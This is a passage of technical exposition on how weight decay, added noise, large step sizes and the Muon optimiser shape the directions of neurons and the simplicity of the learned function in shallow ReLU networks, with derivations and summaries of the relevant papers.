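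K shrinks with the weights, so maintaining the balance takes a larger residual. Early in compression, K falls roughly like e^(−2λt), so the field grows like e^(2λt). In the experiment, 5,000 updates correspond to time 500, over which this formula gives growth by a factor of 2.7. Weight decay also shrinks the difference a_j² − ‖w_j‖² by e^(−2λt). By epoch 16,000 this difference has fallen to about 4% of its starting value, so the neurons are nearly balanced.

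For a balanced neuron with positive output weight and strength p,

dp/dt = 2p (2q(u) − λ).

The strength of a neuron at u grows if q(u) is above λ/2 and shrinks if it is below. When the strengths level off, any peak that holds neurons must be about λ/2 high, and nearby neurons keep turning toward its top. If two mirror-image groups remain, this condition determines the final function. Its outputs are about 0.130 at x = ±1, where the labels are 0.133, and 0.004 at x = ±1/3, where the labels are 0. Its kinks are at about ±0.31, slightly inside the target's at ±1/3.

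The peak height also determines how fast neurons condense. Near a peak of height λ/2, the angle between two neurons shrinks roughly like e^(−λt). The 64,000 updates of the final stage correspond to a time of 6,400, enough to shrink the angle by a factor of about 600. If λ were ten times smaller, this stage would take about ten times as long.

### Which steps have proofs?

Xu and colleagues prove that the fitting stage occurs in networks with one real-valued input as the width goes to infinity. If the training inputs are distinct and the initial weights are large, within a suitable range, the residuals approach the balance above while K hardly changes.

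Their results for the later stages assume much of the behaviour seen in the experiment. The compression theorem assumes that activation patterns stay fixed and that the field stays small compared with λ at the neurons' directions, and it covers only a time of order 1/λ. The condensation theorem applies to a group of neurons already close to one peak, exactly balanced and inside a single cone. If the peak stays high enough and moves slowly enough, the angles within the group shrink exponentially. A separate theorem bounds the peak's speed by the rate at which the neurons' strengths change, again assuming fixed patterns and exact balance. Nobody has proved that training from random weights satisfies these conditions.

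The final directions need not match the target's neurons: in experiments with three-kink targets, the networks condensed onto more directions than the targets have. The comparison with and without weight decay is still strong evidence that, in this small problem, weight decay causes condensation in place of small initial weights. The network fits the data quickly but takes much longer to become simple.

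### Noise makes the starting weights irrelevant

Adding random noise to the weights at every step can remove the dependence on the starting weights entirely, at least at infinite width. Liang and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. In the limit of infinite width and small steps, the neurons settle into a unique distribution with density proportional to exp(−βΨ), where 1/β is the noise level. For a neuron with output weight a, input length r and direction u,

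Ψ = −a r q(u) + (λ/2)(a² + r²).

The formula shows where neurons can remain as the noise vanishes. If |q(u)| is below λ, Ψ is lowest at zero weights and the neuron shrinks. If |q(u)| were above λ, Ψ would fall without limit as the neuron grew, which cannot happen in equilibrium. Non-zero neurons can therefore remain only in directions where |q(u)| equals λ. (The corresponding value above was λ/2 because the two papers scale the data loss differently.)

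Inside one activation cone, q is linear in the weights, so it can reach this limit in only one direction. Directions on cone boundaries need a separate argument, but the total is still at most

2P − 1,

where P is the number of linear splits of the training inputs. A linear split divides the inputs into two groups with a hyperplane that touches none of them. Swapping the two groups does not count as a new split, and one group may be empty.

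For four points in the plane, no three on a line, there are eight ways to divide them into two groups:

- All four points can be on one side, which gives one split.
- One point can be separated from the other three in four ways. A line can achieve all four if the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral.
- The points can be divided into two pairs in three ways. For a convex quadrilateral, a line can achieve two of these, but it cannot separate one diagonal pair from the other.

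So P is 7. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, a line can split the points into pairs in all three ways but cannot isolate the inner point, and P is again 7. Either group in a split can be the active one, so the 7 splits give 14 activation patterns. Excluding the pattern with no active inputs gives the bound of 13 directions.

The bound does not depend on the width, but it grows quickly with the size of the dataset. For n points in general position in d dimensions, P is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n − 1, i) for i from 0 to d. For ten points in the plane, the bound is 91, one less than de Dios and Bruna's bound for minimum-norm interpolators.

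Liang and colleagues also prove that no two final directions share an activation pattern, which records whether a direction is active, inactive or exactly at the kink on each input. Two patterns also cannot differ only because one has additional inputs at the kink. The network therefore cannot keep several directions that act the same way on the training data. Every final direction is active on at least one input.

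These results hold for a broad class of starting distributions and do not require small initial weights. Noise also keeps neurons from permanently leaving a cone, the behaviour that stopped the network from fitting the three-point dataset. As the noise vanishes, the penalised loss at equilibrium approaches its lowest possible value, so with a small penalty the network would nearly fit those points.

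The result takes three limits in order, with the width going to infinity first, then the training time, and then the noise going to zero. The theorem on directions also assumes that the neurons' distribution converges as the noise vanishes and that weight decay stays positive. Under these conditions, noise and weight decay together replace the bias from small initial weights. However, the theorem gives neither a training time nor a sufficient finite width, so it is of little use for predicting how soon a real network would condense.

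### The same noise with one input

Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, had already studied this training method for one real input. They proved that, as the noise vanishes, the learned function becomes piecewise linear with at most three kinks between neighbouring training inputs. If there are three, two lie at the training inputs. Unlike the later theorem, theirs also allows the weight decay to go to zero. But it describes only the learned function, so it does not show that the neurons share a few directions.

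The learned function can look quite different from straight lines joining the data. In Shevchenko and colleagues' example, two points at x = −10 and x = 10 both have label 2. A constant function fits them with one neuron of strength 2. Two neurons with kinks at −0.1 and 0.1, each active on one point, need a total strength of only 0.40. With very little weight decay, the penalised loss therefore favours a function that falls from 2 at each data point to about 0.04 in the middle. Liang and colleagues confirm that these are the only places where the solution can have kinks.

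Noise also doesn't guarantee the fewest possible kinks. In one experiment with 1,000 neurons and neither weight decay nor added noise, Shevchenko and colleagues found two kinks where one would have been enough. They cite an earlier result that noise in the labels, rather than in the weights, does lead to the fewest kinks in networks with a skip connection. Such a connection adds a linear function of the input directly to the output.

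### Large steps rule out sharp minima

Gradient descent with finite steps has a further bias that gradient flow lacks. The sharpness λ of a minimum is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix there. Along the direction of greatest curvature, a step of size η multiplies a small displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, the displacement grows and training moves away from the minimum. As *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) notes, gradient descent therefore tends to settle only at minima with sharpness of at most 2/η.

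Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, translate this condition into a restriction on the learned function. A short calculation shows how it works for an interpolator. Let m_j be the sum of neuron j's active inputs divided by n. For the squared loss, the sharpness is at least

Σ_j [(w_j·m_j)² + a_j² ‖m_j‖²] ≥ 2 Σ_j |a_j| |w_j·m_j| ‖m_j‖.

If the sharpness is at most 2/η, the last sum without its factor of 2 is at most 1/η. With one real input, this limits the total change in the function's slope, where the change at each kink is weighted according to the kink's location. A neuron active on few points has a small m_j, so its kink gets little weight. For data spread evenly from −1 to 1, a right-facing kink at x = 0 gets about 800 times as much weight as one at x = 0.9. This is why Mulayoff and colleagues expect trained functions to be smoother near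 the centre of the data than at the edges.

The restriction can prevent a network from fitting noise. Suppose 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 have labels alternating between 0.1 and −0.1. Any function that fits these labels exactly must change its slope by about 20 at each interior point. The weighted total of these changes is about 71, so gradient descent with a step size above about 0.014 cannot settle at an exact fit, whatever the network's width or initial weights.

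*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to minima that do not fit the data exactly. For noise of size σ, the bound becomes 1/η − 1/2 plus a term of order σ + √MSE, up to logarithmic factors, where MSE is the mean squared error relative to the true function. This gives nearly optimal error rates without an explicit penalty on the weights.

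In simulations by Qiao and colleagues, large steps also gave functions with few linear pieces. The bound alone does not require this. Like a norm without biases, it allows a smooth curve as well as a few sharp bends, so it restricts roughness more directly than it restricts the number of directions.

With many inputs, the restriction can become very weak. For example, in a high enough dimension, 1,000 points on the unit sphere can have all pairwise inner products below ½. A neuron of the form a max(0, w(x_i·x − ½)) is then active only on the point x_i, so 1,000 such neurons, one per point, can fit any labels of size 1. With the best choice of a and w, the sharpness is about 0.003, so the minimum is stable for step sizes up to about 700. This pattern of rarely active neurons with large weights is called neural shattering. The calculation shows that large steps would not rule out such a network,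 but not that training finds one.

Stability can still exclude some functions of several inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a function that violates the stability condition at every positive step size. It also proves that, for a fixed step size, the limit of any convergent sequence of stable networks satisfies the condition. Stable networks at that step size therefore cannot approximate this function arbitrarily well, however wide they are.

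Large steps add a bias that does not depend on small initial weights. This bias strengthens the preference for simple functions when the input is a single real number, but when the input has many dimensions, it allows solutions with a separate neuron direction for each data point.

### An optimiser that learns everything at once

The optimiser Muon changes the order in which a network learns. It treats the update to a layer as a matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to about 1, so strong and weak directions progress at the same speed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies how this affects the gradual learning that small initial weights produce.

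In a two-layer linear network, gradient flow from small weights learns the components of the data one by one. A component of strength s appears after a time proportional to 1/s, so one of strength 9 takes a ninth as long as one of strength 1. A simplified version of Muon learns both at the same speed from the start. Each takes a time proportional to √s to complete, so the weaker one finishes first, in a third of the time. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to Vasudeva and colleagues. Simplified Muon trains faster because it avoids the saddle points, but it no longer passes through a series of simpler solutions.

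This theory does not cover shallow ReLU networks, but the neuron equations suggest how Muon would affect them. With a linear teacher and symmetric data, every neuron has the same vector D, so the initial gradient of the input weights has only one non-zero singular value. Muon sets this value to 1, which changes the speed of the update but not its direction, so the neurons should still align. With orthogonal inputs, Muon would reduce the differences in growth that make the network sparse, so the trained network would probably have neurons pointing in more directions.

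Experiments on other networks show that this can affect generalisation. In one, Dragutinović and colleagues took a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources sharing a hidden layer, and trained it on some of the possible input-output pairings. Stochastic gradient descent produced a hidden layer of approximate rank 4, the true dimension of the task, and the network gave correct outputs for the unseen pairings. Simplified Muon fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on the unseen ones, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

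Learning the strongest feature first is not always an advantage. In another experiment, a convolutional network classified MNIST digits that each carried an extra pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was dim, stochastic gradient descent relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, and it did better on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, it became the stronger feature, and Muon did better.

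Changing the optimiser does not necessarily prevent condensation. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with smooth activations using Adam, and the neurons still condensed onto a few lines. Muon appears to weaken the bias from small initial weights specifically where that bias depends on the network learning one thing at a time.
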